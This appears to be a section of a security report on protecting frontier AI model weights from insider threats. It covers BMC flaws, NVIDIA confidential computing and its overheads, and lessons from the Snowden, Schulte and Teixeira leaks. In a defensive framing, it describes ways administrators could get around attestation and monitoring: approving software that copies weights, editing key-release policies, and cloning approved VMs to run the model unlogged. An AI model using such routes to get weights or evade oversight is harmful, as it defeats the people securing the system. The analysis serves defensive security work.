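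On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC software package, to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. The flaw allowed attackers to bypass the login. Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalog. US federal agencies had three weeks to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product. CISA did not disclose who had exploited the flaw, how often, or whether the victims included AI companies.

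The findings from 2026 cover far more products. runZero, a company that sells tools for finding and assessing devices on networks, listed eight affected BMC and management product lines, including those of Dell, HPE and Supermicro and the open-source OpenBMC. In August, runZero co-founder HD Moore counted 123 confirmed vulnerabilities, most of them still unpatched, and consolidated them into 35 draft advisories, Network World reported. In September, a runZero post also called *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC. Cloudflare had chosen OpenBMC partly because it expected an open-source project to patch such flaws quickly, which may still be a good reason even though open code isn't always secure.

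Moore also estimated the share of BMCs on companies' internal networks that an intruder could enter without cracking a password. It was about 12% before his team's new findings and is roughly one in three with them. These figures matter for insider threats because insiders may already be on the internal network. But the sample consists of runZero's customers, and frontier AI developers may protect their controllers better or worse than the average customer.

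This testing shows that products in data centers have serious weaknesses, but not how often insiders exploit them. Researchers can find flaws that no one has exploited, and CISA's listing is evidence of real attacks but doesn't distinguish insiders from outsiders. The lack of publicly known insider cases isn't very reassuring, since NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can be difficult or even impossible to detect.

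### What a patch leaves in place

Many of these weaknesses are defects, which patches can fix. In 2026, for example, Cisco released updates for a critical flaw in its server management controller that could have given attackers administrator access, according to CERT.AZ's *Critical authentication vulnerability discovered in Cisco Server Management module*.

Patches sometimes fail. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, bypassed Supermicro's fix for a flaw in its BMC firmware validation. A flaw in this check is especially troublesome because operators rely on it to tell whether firmware is genuine, including the firmware that contains the fix. Patches also work only if owners install them, and NIST has observed that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware.

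Other weaknesses are in the design of IPMI, the protocol that many BMCs use for remote management. SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers* reported that in July 2026 researchers found more than 24,000 servers on the public internet exposing password hashes because of a weakness in a version of IPMI introduced in 2004. About a third of the servers had default or easily guessed passwords. Patching one vendor's product doesn't fix the protocol, so operators have to isolate the controllers and choose strong passwords.

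Patching these flaws does almost nothing to limit an infrastructure-level insider with a valid BMC administrator account, because a fully patched BMC still lets its administrators restart servers, change start-up settings, open consoles and install firmware.

A defect in a baseboard management controller (BMC) could give administrator powers to an insider who has no BMC login, such as a network engineer who can reach the management network. The number of vulnerabilities in a company's controllers is therefore some indication of its insider risk, but the number of people with BMC accounts and what those accounts permit are probably better indicators.

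Restricting what authorized users can do requires different measures. An operator can create a role that permits restarts but not firmware changes for the staff who deal with crashed servers at night. It can require a second person to approve console sessions on machines that hold sensitive models. It can also lock the secure boot setting so that an ordinary BMC account can't switch it off, though all three measures slow down repairs.

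### Firmware in the NIST draft

Guo and Tomlinson devote about a page of their draft to firmware. They treat the ordinary powers of the baseboard management controller (BMC) over start-up settings and updates as a source of risk, as well as its defects. Their list of specific BMC weaknesses comes from NVIDIA's post, so it doesn't independently confirm NVIDIA's findings.

Their main remedy is a hardware root of trust, which they say is effective against hardware and firmware attacks, including those on the UEFI. They also recommend zero trust, the principle that a system should continuously authenticate and authorize every user and device, wherever a request comes from. Applied to BMCs, this would rule out shared accounts and open management networks. However, they don't mention BMCs, session recording or re-verification after a repair in their chapter on solutions. They want a person to approve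 critical actions, but their examples concern putting models into production, not installing firmware.

Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that their list of measures is incomplete, and they leave personnel and the supply chain to a related project. The comment period ended on September 25, 2026, and the final version may be more specific. An operator could plausibly claim to follow the current draft even if a BMC administrator acting alone can change how a server starts.

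## How confidential computing limits administrators

Confidential computing is meant to stop a host administrator from reading a running model's weights, which genuine firmware alone doesn't prevent. The processor and the accelerators block the host system and the hypervisor from accessing the workload's memory. They also produce signed evidence that a remote service can check before it releases the key to the weights. Administrators can still start, move and stop virtual machines, but they shouldn't be able to see inside them.

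### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on NVIDIA GPUs in servers that a cloud provider administers. The developer encrypts the weights on its own premises and uploads only the encrypted file, which the provider's storage administrators can't read. It keeps the key in a service that the provider doesn't run, so for now it has to trust only the people who run that service.

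One of the provider's engineers switches the GPUs to confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, the command can come from the host or through the BMC and takes effect only after the GPU resets. A lock then blocks access to the GPU's memory until the firmware has wiped it. The engineer can switch the mode off in the same way, but that reset also wipes the weights, and the GPU will then fail the checks described below.

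The engineer also starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a temporary key made for that machine alone. The encryption engine is in the processor's memory controller, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 analysis of NVIDIA's system by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. A host administrator who reads this memory gets only scrambled data, and no host setting can make the processor reveal the key. The developer now has to trust the processor's maker, Intel or AMD, because NVIDIA's GPUs can't provide confidential computing without a processor that supports it.

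Next, the hardware has to prove its identity and show what it has loaded. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU does this. A verifier sends the GPU a random number, so that nobody can replay an old report. The GPU includes the number in a report of its measurements and signs the report with a key that it derived at start-up. An identity key embedded in the chip certifies that signing key. The verifier traces the signatures back to NVIDIA, checks with one NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, gets the expected measurements from another, and compares them with the report. The processor produces a similar report on the virtual machine.

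To pass off a machine with altered software as an approved one, an administrator would have to forge its attestation report, which would take a secret key from inside a chip. But the developer relies on NVIDIA for nearly everything used to check the GPU: the chip, its firmware, the list of correct measurements and information about revoked certificates.

The key service then compares both reports with its release policy, a list of the hardware and software that may receive the key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a model's decryption key can go to the virtual machine once NVIDIA's attestation service has verified the evidence from the processor and GPU together. In EnclaveX, the key service runs in a protected environment, and the developer verifies it by attestation before giving it a policy. The administrator of the model's host can't overrule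 that policy, but anyone who can edit it can change which hardware and software may receive the key.

It's important that this check happens outside the machine. NVIDIA (2025) explains in the release notes for its confidential computing software that the GPU driver does not accept work until a "ready" flag is set. NVIDIA's attestation software can set the flag, but so can a user by hand. Someone who controls the virtual machine could therefore skip the GPU's attestation, but the GPU would be empty and they would have no key to the weights.

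The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights inside its encrypted memory. The GPU can't read that memory, so the driver re-encrypts the weights with a session key it shares with the GPU and copies them to a shared area called a bounce buffer. The host can read this buffer, but everything in it is encrypted. The GPU fetches the weights, decrypts them and keeps them in a protected region of its own memory.

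From then on, the provider's administrators shouldn't be able to read the model, but they can still interrupt it by cutting the power or disconnecting the network, which NVIDIA's protections don't cover. The temporary keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs (including the B200 and B300). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes what each generation covers. The biggest difference is in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server.

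| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Same |
| Connection between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| BMC's view of the GPU | Anonymous health information only | Same |
| Devices attached to the connections to intercept data | Covered, except on NVLink | Covered |
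| Sophisticated physical attacks | Not covered | Not covered |

A large model has to be split across several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. On Hopper, these results cross NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA reduces the risk by assigning all eight GPUs in the server, and the switches between them, to one virtual machine, so that no other customer shares the links. This does not protect against someone who can attach equipment to the board, which is presumably why NVIDIA added NVLink encryption in Blackwell.

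The restriction on the BMC helps limit the administrators described in the previous section. Without confidential mode, a BMC can give access to the GPU's firmware, performance counters and inventory. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every path from the BMC that could reach the customer's data and disables a hardware debugging port. A BMC administrator can still restart the server, but whatever starts next has to pass attestation before it gets the weights.

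NVIDIA's software did not initially support everything in the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper, from August 2025, describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per machine. By mid-2026, Asad and Grunseid had eight B200s working together in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection from a single server to a whole rack. A developer therefore needs to know both which GPU and which software version the provider runs to determine what protects its weights.

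Outsiders have trouble checking the design because most of the code that runs inside the GPU is secret. Gu and colleagues pieced together how an H100 works from its traffic with the driver, NVIDIA's patents and a conference talk. They found that the talk and the patents assign attestation to different processors within the GPU. This doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part, but it leaves a fairly basic fact about the design uncertain. They also tested how well the system protects data moving between the CPU and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

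### Are the weights encrypted in the GPU's memory?

Jain and colleagues write in their CloakLM paper that confidential computing controls who may read the GPU's memory but leaves the model's weights there in plaintext, because decrypting them every time the model uses them would be too slow. A paper by Asad and Grunseid contradicts this, describing the weights as encrypted the entire time, including in GPU memory.

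NVIDIA's documentation supports Jain and colleagues' account but doesn't settle whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe data moving from the bounce buffer into the GPU's protected memory, where the GPU decrypts and then processes it. Elsewhere they mention keys for encrypting and decrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean that the GPU's memory is encrypted, or only that the keys protect data on its way there.

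In the release notes, NVIDIA states that traffic between the GPU and its memory is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, but makes no such statement about the B200. The difference makes sense because NVIDIA's large data-center GPUs have their memory in the same package as the GPU, where it is much harder to attach anything to the connection. Gu and colleagues also write that code and data must be in plaintext in an H100's memory before the GPU can process them.

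The weights are therefore in plaintext, protected by hardware access control, on an H100 and almost certainly on a B200. Asad and Grunseid were measuring speed and assumed the security guarantee held, so they may have written "encrypted" where "protected" would have been more accurate.

Leaving the memory unencrypted changes little for a host administrator, since the access control blocks them either way. It matters if someone finds a flaw in the firmware that enforces the access control, or reaches the memory physically, because they would get usable weights without needing a key. For this reason, Jain and colleagues present CloakLM's scrambling of the memory layout as an addition to confidential computing.

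### What it costs in speed

Few developers would turn on confidential computing if it halved a cluster's output. Asad and Grunseid measured its effect on performance in a June 2026 paper. They work for a company in this business, but their design is careful. They ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200s, using the same disks and identical model files. The two runs differed only in whether the GPUs' confidential mode was on and whether the virtual machine was confidential.

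Their models ranged from small ones to Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters. MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion, provided their main result.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 2–3% lower |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | Under 1% at most settings, 6.5% at worst |
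| MiniMax-M2.7, typical answers | 4 | 1.5% lower |
| MiniMax-M2.7, typical answers | 8 | About 3% lower |
| MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | 14% lower |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11–13% more time per step |

The arithmetic inside the chips is about as fast as before. The delay comes from communication, and one source is the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU. Each submission takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so

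*extra time per step = number of submissions × about 12 microseconds*

In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters answered eight requests at once, adding one token to each answer per step. The serving software made about 185 submissions per step, which should cause 2.2 milliseconds of delay according to the formula. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, added to a step that had taken 4.51. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179.

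The main way to reduce the slowdown from confidential mode is to record a whole sequence of instructions and submit it to the GPU at once. In a stripped-down test program, steps took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode when the processor submitted each instruction separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them together. Confidential mode also makes standard serving software wait for the GPU to finish sending back tokens after each step, and a background process can do this waiting instead.

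Asad and Grunseid credit these changes with reducing the single-GPU overhead from more than a third to under 1%. However, the two figures come from different models, one about nine times the size of the other. Large models take longer over each step, so a fixed delay slows them proportionally less, which may explain some of the improvement. Asad and Grunseid also report that the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which suggests that the background process accounts for most of the improvement.

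The encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It lowers the usable speed of NVLink by 10% to 18%, and the resulting slowdown depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and still gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. Longer answers also reduce the slowdown, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the question. When Asad and Grunseid lengthened the answers from 256 tokens to 2,048, the slowdown fell from 14% to about 1%.

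Loading a model is also much slower. In one test, data moved from the processor to a GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without the protection. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of a one-terabyte model at the slower speed, they would take about 36 seconds instead of two or three, which hardly matters for a service that then runs for weeks.

Other measurements vary widely. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on the newer B300 and found throughput 1.0% to 7.5% lower. It advertises 98% of normal performance in its headline, but the average loss over its 14 settings is just under 4%. Schambach and colleagues used different software and an older GPU, the H200, and measured overheads of 35% to 63% for a model with 8 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid would expect the fixed delays to slow small models like this one the most.

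A well-tuned service for a large model probably loses a few percent of its capacity to confidential computing. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a 3% loss is equivalent to 3,000 accelerators. A developer would notice that expense, but it is far too small to force a choice between security and a usable product.

Asad and Grunseid's training figure of 11–13%, however, is for a single server, and it rose to 24% when they trained the 41-billion-parameter model in a more compressed number format. Frontier developers train across many servers. In confidential mode, the GPUs can't send data straight to the network card, so all data moving between servers has to go through the processor and the slow bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this detour. They expect a new hardware standard to remove it eventually, but the standard wasn't available on their system.

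### The processor and physical access

The most direct criticism of Blackwell comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. They object that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's protected environment. They want the accelerator to enforce both itself, so that even a completely compromised host cannot get into it.

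The GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine because the driver that configures the GPU runs inside it, and because it handles the decrypted weights before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection as well. They list twelve papers, most of them from 2024 or later, on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of the technology. AMD and Intel have to fix these flaws by updating firmware and the processor's internal code. A release policy that accepts any genuine processor, even with old firmware, would send the key to machines with known flaws.

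Thiergart and colleagues' further objection, that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, is a little too sweeping. NVIDIA claims to protect against someone who inserts a device into the connection between the processor and the GPU, or between the processor and its memory. It excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to reach the memory inside, which is difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip.

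The boundary between basic and sophisticated physical attacks has become harder to defend. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could break the protections of Intel's and AMD's processors. Both companies replied that their products were not designed to withstand such attacks. That is a fair description of the products, but it leaves whoever controls the building responsible for preventing the attacks.

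Confidential computing protects an AI developer best against administrators who work remotely through the hypervisor, the host system or the BMC, and less well against a technician who has time alone with the machine and the support of a well-equipped laboratory. The developer still needs locked racks, escorts and cameras. If the cloud provider supplies them, the developer has to trust the provider's guards, though it no longer has to trust the provider's host administrators.

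Thiergart and colleagues want the hardware to take over some of this work, with tamper protection around every part of the accelerator where data is in plaintext. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the processor from the trusted computing base, as a sign that an accelerator can enforce its own isolation. But they warn that new security features take years to develop and that buyers have to influence chip makers while chips are still being designed.

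### Who approves the code

Attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is harmless. If the key service releases the weights to version 12 of the serving software, the protection is only as good as the process that approved version 12.

An engineer who administers the hosts and can also approve new software versions can't read the weights from the host, but she could approve a version that saves a copy of them somewhere she can reach. The processor and GPU would attest correctly to the new software, it would be on the key service's approved list, and the weights would arrive as usual. The cryptography would work correctly but wouldn't protect the weights from her. The same is true if she can edit the release policy, since she could add her own software to it.

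Confidential computing therefore works best when different people administer the machines, approve the code and control the release policy. Cloud hosting provides some of this separation, because the provider runs the machines and the developer does the other two jobs. On the developer's own hardware, one infrastructure team may do all three. A developer might thus be quite well protected against its cloud provider's staff while its own senior engineers could still get the weights.

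A two-person rule for approving code helps if the second person can tell what they are approving. Reviewers read source code, but attestation measures the program built from it, so someone other than the author needs to build the reviewed source and confirm that the measurement matches. A record of every approved measurement, kept where the approvers can't edit it, would let an investigator see later which versions could have received the key.

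Thiergart and colleagues would extend the check to all code that runs on the accelerator, down to individual operations, and have the accelerator refuse anything unsigned. They note that someone might still get data out by combining approved operations in an unapproved order. In their draft, they suggest having firmware enforce an approved order, or allowing only large blocks of operations that somebody has checked as a whole.

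Administrators can also reach a confidential virtual machine through the software that orchestrates it. Many clusters run these machines under Kubernetes, the orchestration software described earlier, and Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can often open a command line inside one, with full privileges. The system provides this access for routine maintenance, and it remains available even though the hypervisor's administrators are locked out. EnclaveX releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, rather than to the virtual machine as a whole, and disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. Some of its designers work for Scontain, which makes the software it builds on, and their tests concentrate on speed, so the evidence that EnclaveX keeps administrators out is weaker than the case for its approach.

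An administrator who can't read the weights might still try to run unrecorded jobs by starting a second copy of the approved virtual machine. The copy would pass attestation because it is the approved software, and a poorly designed key service would give it the key. If the code inside requires a valid login and sends a log entry for every query, the copy is not much use for secret work. If the login check runs on another machine and the model responds to anyone who can connect, the administrator could use a frontier model in secret. EnclaveX ties each key release to a particular virtual machine, so a second copy would need a separate entry in the policy.

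The protection also hides information from honest administrators. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs switch off the performance counters and most of the profiling tools that show what a job is doing, since these could reveal information about the data. Power draw remains visible, so a security team looking for unauthorized jobs could tell that a GPU was busy but would have less information about what it was running.

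### Use by frontier developers

Existing confidential computing products can run large models, but performance tests with other companies' published models don't show whether frontier developers use these products for their own weights. Jain and colleagues claim that most inference runs without confidential computing and attribute this to added delays of roughly 10% to 20%, but they don't give a count of deployments. The newer Blackwell measurements suggest that delay is becoming a weaker reason to avoid confidential computing.

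The variety of chips may be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post by elsiejang1. Each type of chip has its own security design, and a developer that protects its weights on one type gains little if an administrator can read the same weights on another. According to the same post, Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, but the post is a secondhand source on a subject that changes quickly.

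A developer could start by keeping one unreleased model on a few dozen Blackwell servers, with different people controlling the key service and code approval. Internal testing needs far fewer machines than a public product, and losing a few percent of performance would hardly matter. Protecting the training run that produced the model would be much harder, because the weights would spend months spread across many servers, and nobody has published a comparable measurement of the slowdown in that setting.

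## System administrators in intelligence leaks

Some of the best public evidence of what administrators have done with secrets on the systems they run comes from US intelligence agencies, because leaks there led to trials, audits and official reviews. Companies seldom publish as much about their insiders. Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira all had jobs that included looking after computers or networks, and all took far more material than those jobs required them to see.

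### Edward Snowden

In 2012, Snowden became a systems administrator at the NSA's site in Hawaii, employed by the contractor Dell. His work included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. That July he began copying classified documents in bulk, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). By the time he left in May 2013, he had removed about 1.5 million of them.

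Snowden's administrator privileges let him search other employees' personal network drives. The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but his copying didn't set them off because his job legitimately involved transferring large amounts of data. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's own network drive was unusually full and asked him about it, and he gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

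The committee thought fairly simple controls would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have detected the misuse of bulk-downloading tools, disabled removable media on the workstations of people who did not need it, and required two people for any transfer to such media.

In March 2013, Snowden took an analyst's job at another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. He could still get into his old workplace and went back after hours to remove documents, although his new job did not require it. In May he asked for medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on June 3, when he failed to return, and reported him to NSA security on June 5. *The Guardian* published the first article based on his documents the same day, and four days later he identified himself as the source. He then went to Russia, which granted him asylum. He has not been tried,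 so the evidence against him has not been tested in court.

This makes the committee's account harder to check. Its staff didn't interview Snowden or his colleagues, and they relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues for those colleagues' views. Snowden called the review "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The disputes described there concern his injuries and education, which matter less here than the missing controls. The Defense Department's inspector general had issued a report about two weeks earlier that gives the same number of documents and nearly the same dates, but it isn't independent confirmation because both accounts draw on the NSA's own investigation.

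### Joshua Schulte

Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA from 2012 to 2016. For part of that time, he was also an administrator of the programs and one of the servers that his group used to build them. In April 2016, after managers moved him to another branch because of a dispute with a colleague, he gave himself administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. The CIA noticed, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. Managers warned him and ordered that another division take over the developers' administrator rights.

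The CIA detected the first abuse and responded within days, but removing Schulte's rights did not close an administrator session he had already opened on a server. On April 20, he used that session to restore his privileges, copy the group's entire archive of tools from the backups, and delete hundreds of log files. Prosecutors identified the server as one that hosted the group's virtual machines, so of these cases, this one is the closest to the hypervisor access discussed earlier.

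The CIA discovered the theft only on March 7, 2017, nearly 11 months later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material as Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes a network that lacked user activity monitoring and a robust record of what happened on its servers. Users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely. The network had no effective controls on removable media, and the group had not walled off most of its sensitive tools from one another.

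Some of these failures made the others worse. With shared passwords, even a perfect log would not have identified the person. Without good logs, the task force could not determine how much Schulte had taken. It estimated at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes.

This network had been formally certified and met all of the CIA's requirements at the time. The agency monitored its main office network but let the teams that ran specialized "mission" systems decide how far to police themselves. Its security reviews and training for people with administrator rights covered the main network but not mission systems. The task force added that no single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure, so nobody was accountable when one wasn't.

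Three trials followed. In 2020, the first jury convicted Schulte only of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. A second jury convicted him of the theft and the leak in 2022, and a third convicted him in 2023 of crimes involving child sexual abuse images. In 2024, a judge sentenced him to 40 years. That is the longest sentence so far for an unauthorized disclosure of defense information outside traditional spying, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*. The sentence also covers his other crimes, so the leak alone accounts for less than 40 years.

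There is less public evidence about how well the CIA fixed these problems. In August 2016, its inspector general found that it had not yet introduced multi-factor authentication for ordinary or privileged users, the House committee reported. Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted part of the task force's report in 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”* described gaps that remained in 2020, including in multi-factor authentication on the network that US agencies use for top-secret communications. A CIA spokesman declined to discuss the report and said only that the agency works to adopt the best technology, according to SecurityWeek.

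### Jack Teixeira and Chelsea Manning

Teixeira was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer and communications networks for an intelligence unit. His work required a top-secret clearance and access to a classified network, but it did not require him to read the intelligence reports on that network. In 2022 and 2023, he shared such reports with people he knew on Discord, a chat service.

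Supervisors saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop, and they saw further suspicious behavior over the next few months. The Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that several members of the unit had deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials. He concluded that a single report could have ended the leak months earlier. He also found that night-shift staff sometimes worked without supervision and that nobody monitored what people printed.

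The documents eventually spread from the small Discord group to larger websites, where journalists found them in April 2023. The FBI arrested Teixeira a week after the first news reports. He pleaded guilty in 2024 to six counts of retaining and transmitting national defense information, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

Chelsea Manning, by contrast, was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, not an administrator. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from databases that analysts could open as an ordinary part of their work. The Army found out because Manning confided in someone she had met online, who told the authorities. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

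Manning was an analyst, so narrower permissions for analysts and restrictions on bulk copying would have helped, while limits on administrators would not. The equivalent at an AI developer is a researcher who is authorized to read a model's weights. A company could spend heavily on securing hypervisors and firmware and still have this problem, and tightening researchers' permissions would not affect the people who run the servers.

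### Two administrators instead of one

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in June 2013, Representative Dutch Ruppersberger asked how Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old systems administrator, had been able to download such sensitive information and leave with it undetected. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, testified that about 1,000 system administrators had that level of authority in certain parts of the agency's networks. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors.

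Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* described a two-person rule for administrators as only one proposal then under consideration. A month later, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported Alexander as saying the NSA had developed a "two-man rule" that required two administrators to work simultaneously to reach key information. Congress later directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to administrators in the top tier of access and to some in the tier below. It also asked the Director of National Intelligence to report on getting the other agencies to adopt the same rule or a similar safeguard.

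The rule is meant to force an administrator who wants to steal something to persuade or deceive a colleague. Deceiving one may not be very hard. The administrator who asked Snowden about his full network drive was in effect a second person, and a plausible answer seems to have satisfied him. According to the committee, other colleagues gave Snowden their login credentials when he asked, and one of them later lost his security clearance and resigned. A second administrator adds protection only if he understands the task, has time to look at it, and can refuse without being blamed for delaying the work.

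In August 2013, Alexander announced that the NSA was also cutting its system administrators by about 90% and automating most of their work. Silicon UK's *NSA To Lay Off 90 Percent Of Its System Administrators* reported that the automation plan predated Snowden's leaks and that the agency was speeding it up. According to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013), Alexander argued that machines would probably be better than people at work such as transferring data and securing networks.

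The security expert Bruce Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that anyone could automate 90% of an administrator's job, or that doing so would improve security. He wrote that an agency with the NSA's computing power would still need thousands of trusted administrators, and that some of them would leak.

Alexander's plan would have reduced the number of people who could leak, but it would have given each remaining administrator control of more machines. The people who wrote the automation would themselves have become very powerful administrators. The 90% cut would also have made the two-person rule harder to staff, because the rule takes up more of the administrators' time and the cut would have left far fewer of them.

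### The audit of the NSA's reforms

The two-man rule and the staff cuts were part of Secure the Net, a set of 40 measures drawn up by the NSA. In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. Congress had the Defense Department's inspector general check. His auditors picked seven measures that they considered especially important for controlling administrators, and visited four NSA sites in the first half of 2016. Their findings are in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Government Executive (2017) reported that a redacted version came out in 2017 after a freedom-of-information request.

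| Measure | Auditors' verdict | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | Tiers of access that depend on each administrator's tasks |
| Count of system administrators | Effective | NSA removed privileges from people who didn't need them |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites; no guidance on managing keys |
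| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | Not extended to all high-risk administrators; no formal process for choosing who came first |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Did not cover everyone with privileged access |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Fewer people authorized to use removable media for transfers | Not effective | The number rose |

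The NSA reported that it had finished reducing the number of privileged users in July 2013. When the Department of Defense Inspector General asked for evidence, officials could not document how many there had been before or after the reduction. They had kept the original list by hand in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency had taken privileges away from a group of users and made them apply again, which produced its first reliable count. The auditors objected that the NSA had reported this count as a reduction when it should have been the starting point for one. The number of privileged users kept rising after that.

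Much the same happened with the people allowed to transfer data on removable media. The list of these people had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014, the NSA made everyone reapply. It received fewer applications than its earlier estimate, which it acknowledged it could not substantiate, but it counted the difference as a reduction and closed the measure in March. Over the following year, it approved more and more people.

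The auditors did not directly test Alexander's 90% target, because privileged users are a broader group than system administrators and the published version leaves out the numbers. Still, a 90% cut in administrators is hard to reconcile with a steady rise in the number of people with privileged access.

They didn't test his two-man rule either, at least not as he had described it. In the audit, two-person access refers to entering server rooms. Two-stage authentication makes one administrator prove her identity in two ways, which helps against a stolen password but doesn't stop her from misusing her own access. The published audit therefore doesn't show how often two administrators had to work together at a keyboard.

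The auditors saw unlocked racks and other unsecured equipment at the sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, inside the rooms that the physical version of the rule was supposed to protect. Anyone properly admitted to repair one server might have been able to reach many others.

The NSA's technology director agreed with all of the recommendations, though the auditors thought his replies did not fully address some of them. He called the agency's progress "a good news story" and said that no set of measures could eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed that the risk could not be eliminated but thought the NSA could have reduced it further. They said it had not done so because it lacked an overall plan with a way to measure completion. NSA officials had sometimes documented their work on a measure only after reporting it as complete. The technology director attributed this to urgency, which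 is a reasonable excuse for the summer of 2013 but less so for 2016.

The four sites were not a random sample, and the NSA may have fixed these problems in the ten years since. But it had strong reasons to carry out these reforms, including an enormous leak and pressure from Congress, and it reported unfinished measures as complete. An AI developer's announcement of a two-person rule deserves similar caution until someone has inspected the server racks and counted the administrator accounts.

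### What carries over to AI developers

Snowden's file transfers are the most worrying precedent because an AI developer's storage and infrastructure staff routinely move very large files, including weights, between machines and sites. An alert for unusually large transfers may exclude these staff or go off so often that nobody investigates. It would be more useful to match each copy of the weights to an approved task and ask about any copy without one.

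Schulte's situation could also arise at an AI company, where an engineer might write software for a cluster and help run it. His case is a reason to follow the earlier advice to send logs to a system with different administrators, since he could delete the logs on the machines he controlled. It is also a reason to end someone's open sessions when removing their rights. Both he and Snowden used access left over from an earlier role, and people at a fast-growing company change roles often.

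A research cluster may also resemble the CIA's mission systems, because its builders want speed and flexibility and may set it up outside the controls that cover the company's laptops and email. A security review of the office network would reveal little about gaps in the cluster, such as the ones OpenAI disclosed in its monitoring of training and inference runs.

The comparison is weaker on size. Model weights are large, and the CIA's task force thought that size had helped protect a folder of finished tools known as Gold. It judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, which was better protected than the material WikiLeaks published and, at several terabytes, harder to export.

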